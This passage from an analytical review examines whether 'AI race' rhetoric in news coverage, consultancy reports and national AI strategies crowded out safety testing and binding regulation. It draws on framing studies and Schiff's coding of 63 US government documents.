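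The peak came before any government had published a national AI strategy and before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world Go champion in March 2016. In 2015 the Killer Robots frame was almost as common as the competition frame, and that July AI researchers warned of a global AI arms race in an open letter against autonomous weapons. Some of the 2015 articles may therefore have repeated a warning from people who wanted to prevent a race.

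Imbrie and colleagues offer a different account, in which foreign-policy writing hardened between 2012 and 2015 and general newspapers then followed. This is possible, but *Foreign Affairs* contributed only one article to the earlier count, so most of the hardening would have to come from *Defense One*.

### Contest words within twenty characters of "AI"

The 125,567 articles were too many to read, so the team classified them with a search rule. An article counted as using the competition frame if a contest word appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. These words included forms of "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle", "competition", "conflict", "rivalry" and "strategic advantage".

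Twenty characters is only three or four words, so the rule catches "AI arms race" but would probably miss a sentence warning that whoever leads in artificial intelligence will write the rules for everyone else. It could also catch a notice about a students' "AI competition". It does catch rivalry between companies, which counts towards the frame but is not race language. The hand coders counted company rivalry too, and one of their model examples of the frame is a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook and DeepMind in speech-processing contests.

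Two checks suggest that the keyword rule misses many articles. The team sampled 250 articles and found six in which the rule had overlooked a frame. If the same rate held for all the articles in which the rule found no frame, it missed about 2,900, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. In the hand-coded sample of LexisNexis articles, 649 of 9,984 (6.5%) had the competition frame, compared with 1.4% under the keyword rule. The samples may differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the rule misses.

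Hand coding has its own weakness. Pairs of coders agreed on 97% of whole articles but only 87% of paragraphs. Since only about 7% of paragraphs contained the frame, two people who each marked 7% at random would also agree about 87% of the time. The coders could tell which articles used the frame, but they may not have agreed on which paragraphs did.

The source with the most hits was PR Newswire, with 380, more than a fifth of the total. PR Newswire is a service that distributes announcements companies write and pay for, so these hits are not journalism. Dividing each source's hits by its share of the AI articles gives a rough rate of use:

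| Source | Share of AI articles | Uses of the competition frame | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire (press releases) | 28% | 380 | 1.1% |
| PRWeb (press releases) | 10% | 99 | 0.8% |
| Business Wire (press releases) | 5% | 30 | 0.5% |
| Morningstar | 8% | 111 | 1.1% |
| TheStreet.com | 6% | 109 | 1.4% |
| Forbes | 6% | 230 | 3.1% |
| *The New York Times* | 3% | 105 | 2.8% |
| All sources | 100% | 1,702 | 1.4% |

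The three press-release services supplied about 30% of the competition hits, so a good part of what looks like press coverage is companies' own text. But they supplied about 43% of the AI articles, and they used the competition frame roughly half as often as the other sources. Forbes and *The New York Times* used it nearly three times as often as PR Newswire. If companies were spreading race language through the media, they were not doing it mainly through their own announcements.

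The LexisNexis data also leave out *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *MIT Technology Review*. The *Journal*'s March 2018 article "The New Arms Race in AI", which *Mainframes* cites as typical, is therefore not in the larger count. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2019 study by Chuan, Tsai and Cho that partly fills this gap. The study analyzed 399 articles from the *Journal*, the *Post* and *The New York Times*. Most ran in the business and technology sections, and the dominant frame was productivity and profit.

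None of this covers the newspapers that French or Korean officials read. There is a little evidence about who shaped British coverage. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) cites an analysis of six mainstream British outlets in which industry led the debate, ahead of academic research and political speeches. This suggests that industry influenced AI coverage in general, but that coverage may well have been about products rather than a race.

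### The consultancies and the size of the prize

Consultants' reports reached governments more directly than newspapers did, because they contained figures a strategy could quote. In *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, published by Accenture in September 2016, Purdy and Daugherty treated AI as a new factor of production alongside capital and labour. They estimated how fast twelve developed economies would be growing in 2035 with and without it. In their estimates, AI raised annual growth from 2.6% to 4.6% in the United States and from 0.8% to 2.7% in Japan. The model assumes that employment stays constant in the long run and that countries realise half of AI's technical potential to do workers' tasks.

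The charts effectively rank the twelve countries, but no country gains at another's expense, and China is not included. The closest Purdy and Daugherty come to race language is a warning to policymakers and business leaders about missing out on the opportunity.

They also asked governments for more regulation in some places and less in others. They suggested revisiting laws such as a 1967 New York rule that drivers keep one hand on the wheel, which might hold back automatic lane-centring. They wanted new rules where doctors avoided diagnostic AI for fear of malpractice claims. They praised the British Standards Institution's work on robots and called for a code of ethics and concrete standards, because unresolved ethical questions could slow AI down. The standards therefore serve growth, as in the pattern called subordination above, but they are not weakened.

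A review for the British government repeated Accenture's estimate of what AI could add to the economy, and a trade-press article later attributed the estimate to the government under a headline about an arms race. Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016), the press release for its report, gave a scenario in which AI added an extra $814 billion to the British economy by 2035 and raised annual growth from 2.5% to 3.9%. In October 2017, the government received an independent review of the AI industry from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, the chief executive of an AI company. Hall and Pesenti (2017), in *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, gave the same figures in almost the same words, prefaced by "it has been estimated". In April 2018, eighteen months after Accenture's press release, Blackman (2018) wrote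 in *The new tech arms race*, a survey of national strategies, that the British government "reckons" AI could add $814 billion.

Accenture, which estimated the potential gain, had not used race language. That language came from Blackman's headline and from the British government, which had already presented the review as a way to stay ahead of competitors. The British text that Blackman quotes mentions heavy investment by other countries and describes Britain as a centre of expertise "for the present at least".

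*Sizing the prize*, by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, followed in June 2017 with the best-known figure of the period, that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. China would gain $7.0 trillion, a 26% boost to its GDP, and North America $3.7 trillion, or 14.5%. Northern Europe's boost would be 9.9%. PwC asked very little of governments because it was writing for businesses. It described a race between firms, some of which might build an "unassailable" lead in customer data. In a page on governance, PwC tells companies to consider ethics, bias and whether a layperson could understand their AI's reasoning, mainly to keep people's trust.

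PwC described its results as the potential size of a prize and warned against reading them as growth forecasts. It launched the report at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China, and within a day the World Economic Forum (2017) told its readers that global GDP "will be 14% higher", omitting PwC's "up to". China Daily's *China to reap rewards of AI economic boost* (2017) led with China's gains. Quartz, an American business site, pointed out that almost half of the projected gains would go to China. PwC had not said that any region was losing, but readers could easily take its map comparing regions as a ranking.

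China's State Council issued its AI development plan the following month. A plan of that scale must have been largely drafted by the end of June, so PwC's forecast is unlikely to be the source of China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

McKinsey's *Notes from the AI Frontier* of September 2018 put the global economic gain from AI at about $13 trillion by 2030. The report compared countries and warned that AI could widen the gap between leading economies and the rest. The risks it discussed were mostly to workers, weaker firms and poorer countries, a separate subject from testing AI systems before use.

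Imbrie and colleagues list both the PwC and the McKinsey reports as examples of the Economic Gold Rush frame, which stresses total gains over relative gains. In the news, that frame peaked in 2018, three years after the competition frame did, and only 40 articles used both. This evidence suggests that the consultancies led the press, and perhaps governments, to expect enormous wealth from AI, but the idea of a race was already in circulation.

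### Investors' notes and league tables

Other reports did compare countries as competitors. Goldman Sachs's *China's Rise in Artificial Intelligence* came out at the end of August 2017, some weeks after the Chinese plan, and assessed China's talent, data, infrastructure and computing power for investors, who wanted to know which companies would benefit. The bank was reacting to Chinese policy at least as much as anticipating it.

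*Who Is Winning the AI Race: China, the EU or the United States?* was the most openly race-minded report. It was published in August 2019 by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of data. It scored the three on talent, research, development, adoption, data and hardware, giving the United States 44 points out of 100, China 32 and the EU 23. No category rewarded safety or testing. The report advised the EU to reform its regulations so that companies could use data for AI more easily. This is a clear form of the handicap argument, because a government could climb the table by loosening its rules but not by testing diagnostic software. The ranking cannot have shaped the strategies or initiatives of China, France, Germany and the United States, which had already been announced.

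The readiness rankings used broader criteria. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, first published its Government AI Readiness Index in 2017, with the United Kingdom at the top of 35 OECD countries. It measured how well placed governments were to use AI in public services, and countries liked to quote a good position. In 2020 Oxford Insights added a separate index of responsible use for 34 countries, and the order changed sharply. Estonia came first, while the United States, which led on readiness, fell into the lower half. Most rankings before 2020 did not measure responsible use, and including it evidently changes which countries lead.

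### Putin's lesson and Hogarth's essay

Vladimir Putin supplied the most quoted sentence about the AI race on 1 September 2017, when he told pupils in a televised lesson that whoever becomes the leader in AI will rule the world, as RT's *Whoever leads in AI will rule the world* (2017) reported. He also said that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. The remark was not policy, and Russia did not publish an AI strategy until October 2019. It gave headline writers a slogan for a contest that other governments were already describing. China's plan had come out about six weeks earlier, and the Obama White House reports almost a year earlier.

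The British technology investor Ian Hogarth named the phenomenon in his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. He predicted that machine learning would destabilise economies and militaries enough to make governments protect their own AI companies, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. He expected this contest to speed up AI development. By "arms race" he mostly meant a competition in which part of the value of an achievement comes from being ahead of someone else, with a smaller, literal weapons race within it.

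Hogarth's evidence was largely the strategies themselves. His list of events in the race includes China's 2014 semiconductor fund, the Obama report of 2016 (widely read in China, he notes), the French and British plans, and South Korea's May 2018 plan to join the global top four in AI by 2022. His published argument cannot have been the source of the language in documents it cites. His talks are a more plausible source, since he had spent nine months presenting the argument to researchers, investors, politicians and policymakers before publishing it. But the Conservative MPs he spoke to were apparently not persuaded, and brought up British Leyland, the state-owned carmaker whose failure had put their party off industrial intervention.

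He also called the nationalism he predicted a dangerous path, wanted AI to become a global public good in the long run, and argued that more state money would make it more important to fund research on reducing the risks. He treated regulation as a tool of rivalry, ranking the setting of standards to suit a country's own concerns and companies as the second most common way governments pursue their interests in AI. His main proposal for Britain was to protect companies such as DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million.

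### Whether industry put race language into policy

The claim that industry supplied the race language comes mainly from Ó hÉigeartaigh and from the Transformer article that grew out of his joint research, so the two sources are not independent. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the strong version of the race story is promoted almost entirely in the West, and that many of its promoters gain from it through investment or looser rules.

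According to Transformer, American fears of losing a race to China emerged in 2017, after the State Council published its AI plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS then ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the moment to the space race. Also in 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The anecdote is good evidence that OpenAI tried to use the race to win public funding, but weaker evidence that it succeeded.

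Governments had been talking about leadership before any of these examples. Japan's strategy documents of March 2017, as Blackman quotes them, discussed what was necessary "in order for Japan to lead the world". The United States, Canada, Japan, China and France had all published AI strategies by April 2018, when Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors. Influence ran in both directions. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, invoked China's ambitions to persuade technology companies to do military work.

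The dates fit a narrower claim much better: industry adopted the race language governments were already using and turned it against regulation. Most of the lobbying that Transformer documents took place in the 2020s, including the Pentagon contracts of Palantir and Scale AI, the campaign against California's safety bill, and the National Security Commission on AI, whose final report came out in 2021 under Google's former chief executive. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, found that race and war metaphors were among the four that dominated 300,000 words of talk about AI in the EU, Britain and the United States, but by then the first round of strategies was several years old.

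Technology companies also convinced governments that their countries were behind without lobbying or running a press campaign. Hogarth attributes South Korea's $863 million research programme of 2016 partly to the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo at the board game Go, and describes the match as a "Sputnik moment" for China, where 60 million people watched it live.

Industry can also influence national strategies through the committees that write and oversee them, which a newspaper count would almost entirely miss. Pesenti co-wrote the British review while he was running an AI company, and Canada's advisory committee had members from Google, DeepMind and Facebook. But the British proposals dwelt on staying ahead, while the Canadian strategy, as Blackman describes it, concentrated on research and training and aimed for a leading voice on the ethical and legal implications of AI.

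## How the strategies' own texts use international competition

A count of press articles doesn't show why a government would write about a race, or which measures it defends that way. Several groups of researchers have read the strategies closely to find out. They agree that rivalry between countries is a common theme, but differ on what kept binding rules out of the texts.

### How discourse analysis works

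Discourse analysts hold that a text persuades through what it takes for granted as well as what it argues. Suppose a strategy opens with "Other countries are investing billions in AI, and we cannot afford to fall behind" and announces a research fund on the next page. For the fund to seem obvious, readers have to accept that foreign spending is a loss at home and that the remedy is to spend too. An analyst would identify these assumptions and ask which options the text leaves out, such as buying good systems from abroad once others have paid to develop them. If the same pattern turns up in many documents, it is probably more than one drafter's habit.

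Many of these analysts also think such texts are "performative", meaning they help bring about what they describe. A government that announces an AI-led future attracts investors and researchers, who make that future more likely.

The method depends heavily on judgement. Two careful readers can take the same sentence as a threat or as a commonplace, and someone looking for a race will usually find one. Long quotations and several coders help, but omissions are a harder problem. If an official deleted a testing rule from a draft, or never thought of one, the published strategy gives analysts nothing to interpret. They can identify the omission only by assuming what a complete strategy would contain.

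### One storyline in four countries

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) read fourteen documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They looked for common themes regardless of country, grouped them into building blocks, and worked out how the blocks fitted together. They found much the same story in all four countries.

Drafters first present AI as inevitable. They describe it either as a break with all earlier history or as the latest in a line of industrial revolutions, and in both versions it arrives whatever anyone decides. They then use international competition to present AI as necessary. They tie progress in AI to economic growth, and growth to a society's ability to withstand shocks, so a country that falls behind seems to put its whole way of life at risk. Finally, they present the future as uncertain, with either great wealth or mass unemployment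 possible, and argue that the country therefore needs leaders who will act.

Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this story of unstoppable AI is inconsistent. If it were true, leaders would have little to decide, so drafters have to bring in uncertainty to give leaders a role again.

The competition passage matters in this sequence because it rules out waiting. A government that thought AI inevitable but saw no rivals could let others make the expensive mistakes and adopt the technology later. Once rivals are moving, delay risks falling behind, and a two-year testing programme becomes harder to defend. Bareis and Katzenbach come close to this point when they write that leaders can more easily justify unpopular decisions against the backdrop of a doomsday scenario, such as an AI arms race. But they cite no case of a government dropping a rule this way.

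Bareis and Katzenbach's other main finding is that the shared story led to very different visions. German drafters wrote about manufacturing and the self-determination of each citizen, French drafters about a humanist project, American drafters about free enterprise with fewer barriers, and Chinese drafters about AI that keeps society stable. This counts against a simple form of displacement, because if race language alone decided how governments thought about rules, the four visions should have been more alike. However, Bareis and Katzenbach say they did not focus on policy, funding or regulation, so in their analysis a government that only promised self-determination would look much like one that passed a law.

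The story may still exclude prohibitions. All four governments assume that their countries will adopt AI and differ only over how. A testing rule fits this view because it assumes that hospitals will use the software, while a ban on face recognition in public places fits badly because it treats AI as something a country can refuse. Researchers who look for omissions might therefore find that the strategies omit prohibitions more often than testing rules.

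The fourteen documents include a presidential speech, a web page, a report of a White House summit, two Pentagon summaries and an announcement from June 2021. Defence ministries focus on rivals, so the Pentagon papers probably make the American material sound more competitive than a civilian strategy would. All four countries could also plausibly hope for a leading place in AI, unlike most countries with a strategy.

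### Competition and cooperation in 49 documents

*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, gives a milder picture of the race, based on a larger collection, 49 policy documents published between 2016 and 2018. Six team members coded the passages and met regularly to compare their readings. The team took its idea of a frame from the policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön.

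The frames themselves appear in another publication from the same project. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify three:

- AI is a revolutionary technology, comparable to steam or electricity.
- Countries compete over AI and also collaborate on it.
- Governments should balance the benefits of AI against its risks and make sure that people develop it responsibly.

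The second frame pairs competition with cooperation because the documents do. The American report of 2016, for instance, proposed that the United States lead by coordinating research worldwide. Ulnicane and colleagues compare this to what the sociologist Robert Merton called "competitive cooperation" among scientists, who race to publish first but depend on each other's results. This pairing is close to the "geopolitical innovation race" that Schmid and colleagues found in their 34 papers.

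Ulnicane and colleagues still think that race talk has a downside. They object that it treats AI as zero-sum, when policy could make everyone better off. They also cite the economist Paul Krugman's 1994 essay against the "dangerous obsession" with national competitiveness, and the old complaint that governments fund space races more readily than they deal with poverty. On this argument, education, public health and infrastructure lose out, which is a different kind of displacement from the loss of an AI testing rule. They did not test the argument by comparing budgets.

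The third frame provides better evidence on safety. Governments that declared a wish to lead also promised to manage risks, so race language does not seem to have pushed safety out of the documents. Binding rules seem to have done less well. In their close reading, Ulnicane and colleagues found enthusiasm and progress on ethics guidelines, but caution or even resistance on regulation.

Urgency could also be a reason to regulate. Ulnicane and colleagues quote a 2017 paper from a British parliamentary group on AI, which asked the government to "act quick in guiding the norms and standards" because the technology was moving so fast, rather than because of foreign rivals.

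The 49 documents are in English, come from the European Union and the United States, and include texts by think tanks, consultancies and civil society organisations, which cannot regulate. Their frames therefore describe a policy debate among governments and other organisations, so they are a poor guide to governments in particular.

### Ethics as a rival explanation

Another possible cause of the gap between ethics and regulation is that ethical principles took the place of rules. *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* (Radu, 2021) compared twelve national strategies, from countries as different as Canada, China, Finland and the United Arab Emirates. In all but the Chinese and American strategies, drafters emphasised ethical principles where they might have proposed binding rules. Radu also writes that a focus on ethics has "overshadowed" interest in regulation, but that remark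 is about academic and policy writing in general, not the twelve strategies.

Ethics initiatives could displace regulation even when no one mentioned a race. A government under pressure after a scandal such as Cambridge Analytica can appoint an ethics council within months, which shows that ministers have responded and reduces the demand for a law. The strategies that Radu read announced many such bodies, most with vague mandates, including a Data Ethics Commission in Germany, an advisory council on ethical AI in Singapore and a committee on technology and ethics in Sweden.

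Industry also played a part in this. Businesses that expect regulation have an obvious interest in voluntary principles. Company representatives generally held at least a third of the seats on the new oversight bodies, and Radu found that they often drove the drafting. For example, a former chief executive of Nokia worked with the Finnish team.

Radu's results suggest that ethics cannot fully explain the scarcity of rules. If ethics had crowded out rules, the strategies of China and the United States, which put less weight on ethics, should have had more room for them. But Radu found very few limits on AI anywhere, "from China to Germany". China and the United States are only two cases, and rivalry was also strongest there. Still, the scarcity of rules with or without an emphasis on ethics points to some cause that all twelve countries shared.

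One possible explanation is that governments usually regulate new technology late. Radu compares AI with the internet, which governments regulated only once security and legal problems had become widespread. Some strategies also mention a fear of stifling innovation. A country with no rivals could have this fear, so it becomes a race argument only when drafters add that the innovation will go to another country.

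The comparison cannot settle whether ethics or the race mattered more, because it was not designed to. Radu searched the strategies for words such as "government", "private sector" and "responsibility" to find passages on who would do what, then read them in context. None of the listed search terms concerned rivalry or safety. The selection also left out countries, such as Denmark, that covered AI within a broader digital plan, and every strategy published after February 2019. Of the twelve, Radu names only China, Britain and the United States as aiming to lead the world.

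### What drafters said about their own rhetoric

Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, analysed 22 strategies from 21 European countries, 1,068 pages in all, published between September 2017 and February 2020. Unlike most close readers, they also had some access to the drafting. One of the three sat on three national committees over six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts who had worked on strategies.

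The interviews are good evidence that drafters chose their rhetoric deliberately. One adviser said that in one country "it was the president who imposed the rhetoric", and that elsewhere the theme was fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution (the current wave of digital technology). In another country, leaders wanted to become their region's innovation hub. This suggests that top politicians were one source of race language.

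Drafters also had reasons to calm people down. Another adviser complained of "hysteria" about AI in the media and described an effort to turn it into shared momentum. The drafters Bucher and colleagues spoke to were writing for companies, journalists and the public as well as for officials, and the strategies later became videos and media briefings. Race language may therefore have been aimed partly at outsiders. If so, its presence in a foreword is weak evidence that the civil servants who wrote the chapter on testing believed it.

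The same adviser gave a reason other than rivalry for missing provisions. The team had "very generic goals" in mind and wanted a political mandate for later action, leaving the details to policies for particular sectors. Such a strategy would lack a testing rule for medical software whether or not it mentioned a race, because its drafters would expect the health ministry to write the rule later.

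Bucher and colleagues found that drafters of the 22 texts repeatedly set fear beside hope. The Belgian strategy promises that AI will free people for family and creativity, then warns that the country is "at risk of falling behind". The Czech strategy refers to a "global race for technological dominance". Such passages tend to appear in the part on opportunities and threats, shortly before the goals and measures, and make the measures seem urgent. The same part also contains fears about biased recruitment software, job losses and privacy, which the fear of falling behind did not replace.

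The team also ran the texts through sentiment software, which scores each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences scored neutral or positive. The Austrian and Icelandic strategies had noticeably larger shares of negative sentences, and the warnings in the Icelandic one came near the beginning. The scores are weak evidence about race language, because the software counts a sentence about privacy violations as negative just as it does one about losing to China. It was also designed for social media posts, which are not much like government prose.

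The evidence on intent is thin. It comes from three committees and three interviews, and all the printed quotations are from two advisers. Bucher and colleagues do not name the countries, so readers cannot compare an adviser's account with the finished strategy. They say they used this material for context and do not infer intent from the 22 texts. The article is about how drafters persuade and reports nothing on deletions, which is a larger gap for the question of displacement, since someone who sat on three committees might have seen a safety provision added to a draft and later removed.

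Bucher and colleagues also noticed how alike the European strategies were. They cite other researchers' suggestion that governments use the same stock narratives to avoid blame, since a ministry is rarely criticised for saying what the others say. If a phrase is copied from other strategies, it may have no effect on the rest of the document.

### Competition passages in four countries' documents

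The position of a competition passage in a document shows which measures the drafters wanted it to support and whether a safety or regulatory commitment is nearby.

#### Britain

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) has its clearest competition passage in the last paragraph of the foreword, where the signatories warn that "other countries will seize the advantage" if Britain waits to see what happens. Two ministers signed the foreword, together with Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, whose review had led to the deal. Pesenti was by then a vice president at Facebook.

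The passage introduces a package worth up to £0.95 billion for research, skills, data and business. The executive summary then cites Britain's first place in the Oxford Insights readiness index as evidence that it can succeed.

Earlier in the same foreword, the government makes a safety-related commitment to create an advisory body on data ethics, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, alongside the deal. Some pages later, the document presents the Centre as the means of "leading the world in the safe and ethical use of data", making ethics another area in which Britain can come first. That is close to subordination, but the Centre's role was advisory from the start, and the foreword gives no sign that anyone had planned a stronger body.

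The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) still lists safe and ethical use among its main areas of action, alongside skills and adoption. Because this is the government's own account of its progress, it is better evidence of continued attention than of results. The deal also put £93 million into robots and AI for dangerous workplaces such as nuclear sites, but that money was for using AI to make work safer, not for testing whether AI is safe.

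#### Germany

The harshest German sentence on competition, which Bareis and Katzenbach quote, comes from the High-Tech Strategy 2025 rather than the AI strategy. It claims that "the fast beat the slow" and is about digitalisation in general. The government published the High-Tech Strategy in August 2018, three months before *AI Made in Germany*. The next sentence predicts that success will go to whoever enters new markets early and sets standards there quickly. This presents standards as a way to win, as in the race to write the rules described earlier, though these could be purely commercial standards with no bearing on safety.

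The passages that researchers quote from the AI strategy itself are milder. On page 7, the drafters write that "AI made in Germany" should become a globally recognised mark of quality. This aim is competitive, but it gives the government a reason to care about quality, because a label on unreliable software would soon be worthless. A few pages later, they write that technology must serve human needs and that developers should consult workers when they introduce it. The passage names no body to enforce this, so it is a statement of good intent rather than a provision. Radu found a firmer link to regulation in the strategy's call to consider the legal framework early, with healthcare as a priority.

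The High-Tech Strategy alone suggests that Germany put speed first, while the AI strategy suggests that it wanted to compete on trustworthiness. The same government published both in the same year, so the result of a close reading can depend heavily on the choice of text.

#### Russia

Russia issued its strategy as a presidential decree on 10 October 2019. In CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), paragraph 13 says that Russia could become an international leader and cites its students' success in mathematics and programming contests. Paragraph 16 objects that a few leading participants in the world market are trying to secure their dominance by raising barriers against others. Paragraph 17 calls the strategy a "necessary condition" for joining the world leaders, and paragraph 18 warns that without competitive AI the country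 will "lag behind economically and technologically". The passage on competition therefore justifies the strategy as a whole.

The next paragraph, 19, lists principles that anyone carrying out the strategy must follow. They include human rights, transparency about how AI reaches its results, and a security principle that forbids using AI to harm people intentionally and requires preventing other risks. Paragraphs 24 and 25 promise a system of regulation and a security system covering the development and use of AI. The race language comes directly before the list of principles, which counts against the idea that such language drove safety out of strategies.

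The principles are broad, however, and neither of the decree's dated orders sets a deadline for the promised security system. One gave the government until 15 December 2019 to add AI to its digital economy programme, and the other required it to provide money in each budget from 2020 to 2030. CSET separately noted that the strategy's measures of progress were vague and that it lacked mechanisms for accountability and enforcement. These weaknesses also affected the plans for growth, so they do not show that safety in particular had lost out.

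Later events sharpened the language of rivalry. In February 2024, Vladimir Putin signed about 40 pages of amendments to Russia's AI strategy. TASS reported that they refer to restrictions imposed by "unfriendly countries". Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) files the same amendments under design and testing standards. That database label does not show how strict the standards are, but the government evidently could write about both hostile rivals and technical requirements in the same amendments.

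#### South Korea

South Korea makes the most direct call for less regulation. A strategy that predates its national one of December 2019 describes it as critical for policymakers to adopt a new approach to regulating technology and "remove regulatory obstacles to innovation", in a passage that Radu quotes. Deregulation is itself the proposed measure, and no safety provision accompanies the quoted sentence. The passage shows what officials were thinking before the December 2019 strategy, not what they put into it.

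The stated reason is innovation, not a foreign rival. South Korea did have competitive ambitions, including its goal of joining the global top four in AI. But industry is another plausible source for the sentence, since business people tend to want fewer regulatory obstacles whether or not their country is in a race. Radu cites the country's Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution as an example of industry's part in drafting. A former start-up founder led the committee, which had 25 members from the private sector and five from the government.

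## Counts of competition, ethics and safety in the documents

Close readers have found competition passages next to promises of safety in some documents and next to calls for deregulation in others. They cannot show which pattern is more common, because that requires coding many documents in the same way. The most useful count covers only U.S. government documents.

### Sixty-three American documents

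Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 documents dated between January 2016 and December 2020. Schiff, who also ran the email experiment on state legislators, took them from AI.gov, where the federal government had listed its key strategic documents on AI. He left out three of the 66 listed, one as a near duplicate and two because they had very little about AI. The rest are strategies, technical reports, budget papers, requests for information, statements of ethical principles and international agreements. Most come from the White House, federal departments and the Congressional Research Service, but a few, such as the OECD and G20 texts, are not purely American.

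He coded the documents by paragraph, starting with a list of codes from earlier research and revising it heavily as he read. He marked each paragraph with every code that applied, producing more than 4,100 coded paragraphs from about 2,300 pages. The codes include sixteen policy problems, sixteen policy solutions and three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of growth, the ethics frame stresses its social and ethical consequences, and the geopolitics frame concerns rivalry between states. The geopolitics frame is the closest to race language, but it is probably broader, since his related codes group geopolitics with military matters.

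He counted a document as containing a frame if at least one paragraph used it, and a frame as dominating a document if it appeared more often than either of the others.

| Frame | Documents that contain it | Documents it dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 (94%) | 40 (63%) |
| Ethics | 57 (90%) | 12 (19%) |
| Geopolitics | 37 (59%) | 4 (6%) |

The other seven documents have no single dominant frame. Ethics is almost as common as innovation on the first measure but far less common on the second. Geopolitics is third on both. If something other than ethics set the agenda in these documents, it was economic growth much more often than rivalry with China.

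Schiff did all the coding himself, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed with him. He coded some of the early documents twice to check his own consistency and asked experts to comment on the codebook. The coders in CSET's study of press coverage did not agree reliably on single paragraphs, so small differences between Schiff's totals are weak evidence. Whether a frame appears anywhere in a long report is a more reliable measure, because one misread paragraph rarely changes the result.

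### Safety, risk assessment and standards

Schiff sorts the sixteen problems into "traditional" ones, which innovation policy has always dealt with, such as skills and data, and "transformative" ones about social aims, such as fairness and human rights. He puts safety in a "hybrid" group between the two, with privacy, transparency, accountability and trust. A paragraph on safety could be about the people a system might hurt, or about engineering practice and market acceptance. He found that the documents rarely discussed safety or privacy in terms of effects on people, and often presented them as serving economic or strategic goals.

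Safety must have come up more than 63 times, because the count includes only problems mentioned more than once per document on average. Artificial general intelligence, misinformation and monopolies fell below that threshold. However, the four most common problems accounted for 44% of all mentions: realising AI's benefits, building a skilled workforce, making systems perform better, and security. The five transformative problems accounted for about 16% between them. The other seven problems, including safety, shared the remaining 40% or so, an average of less than 6% each.

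The solutions follow a similar pattern. Four of them make up 53% of the total: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training. Hybrid solutions come next, including impact and risk assessment, monitoring and reporting, and standards. Many documents call for these, but they are among the twelve solutions that make up the remaining 47%, an average of about 4% each.

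These counts are the study's closest measure of safety provisions, but only a rough one. A paragraph that recommends standards in general and one that orders an agency to write a standard by a given date would both count as a mention of standards, but only the second is a provision. The codes also separate material that belongs together when studying displacement. Software that misses tumours on older scanners is a safety problem for the patient, but this codebook could equally count it under "performance and reliability", a traditional problem. Testbeds, where developers try systems out, are a traditional solution. Someone who regrouped the codes around testing would probably find more testing, but would not know how much of it was for safety.

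The documents also contain little evidence of harm that an official could cite to justify requiring tests. Schiff recorded the events that drafters cited to show why AI needed attention. Nearly 96% were traditional events, such as a technical advance or a computer's victory at a game. Forty documents mention at least one of these, and only ten mention a scandal, disaster or protest. Wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition and crashes of self-driving cars hardly appear, although the press covered both.

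### Ethics in the service of innovation

Schiff calls the treatment of ethics in these documents "subsumption". He found that ethical concerns appear prominently in introductions and mission statements but fade in the detailed parts, and that drafters treat them as matters to explore and rank them low among priorities. When drafters do take ethics seriously, they often present it as a means to another end. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, wrote that public trust could "protect and guard against reputational impacts to the Department". The Commerce Department worried that suspicion of bias in systems might slow their adoption.

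Only the last of these signs resembles subordination. The fading between the introduction and the measures is closer to omission, because a document makes no provision for a value it leaves out of its measures. As a rough indication of how large the drop can be, 46 documents mention the public, but only 24 propose any concrete way of engaging it.

In most of Schiff's examples, the higher aim is adoption or growth rather than victory over another country. Rivalry does appear in some, such as a Congressional Research Service report warning that America's competitors "may have fewer moral, legal, or ethical qualms" about military AI. A reader could take that as a reason to loosen American standards or to be proud of them. Schiff also found that the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies were unusually active in setting out ethical concerns. This is evidence against the idea that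 treating AI as a security matter suppresses such concerns, at least in published documents.

Schiff's explanations for the gap between ethical language and concrete measures do not depend on an AI race. Some proposals, such as strict precautionary regulation, may go beyond what American policymakers will accept, and others may seem technically unready. The standards agency NIST reported wide agreement that standards should reflect ethical considerations, but "it is not clear how that should be done". Agencies also tend to translate broad goals into the work they already do, so the road safety regulator can address crashes but not inequality. Schiff presents these explanations as possibilities for others to test.

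He is also unsure that subsumption is always a loss. When engineers turn privacy into a routine software practice, the language of rights may disappear from the text while protection improves. A count of paragraphs cannot show whether protection improved or whether a competitive purpose weakened a test.

### Do geopolitics and ethics appear in the same documents?

If race language displaced ethics in policy documents, documents with the geopolitics frame should lack the ethics frame more often than other documents do. Schiff does not report this comparison, but his totals are nearly enough to calculate it. All three frames (innovation, ethics and geopolitics) appear in 36 documents, and innovation and ethics appear without geopolitics in another 19.

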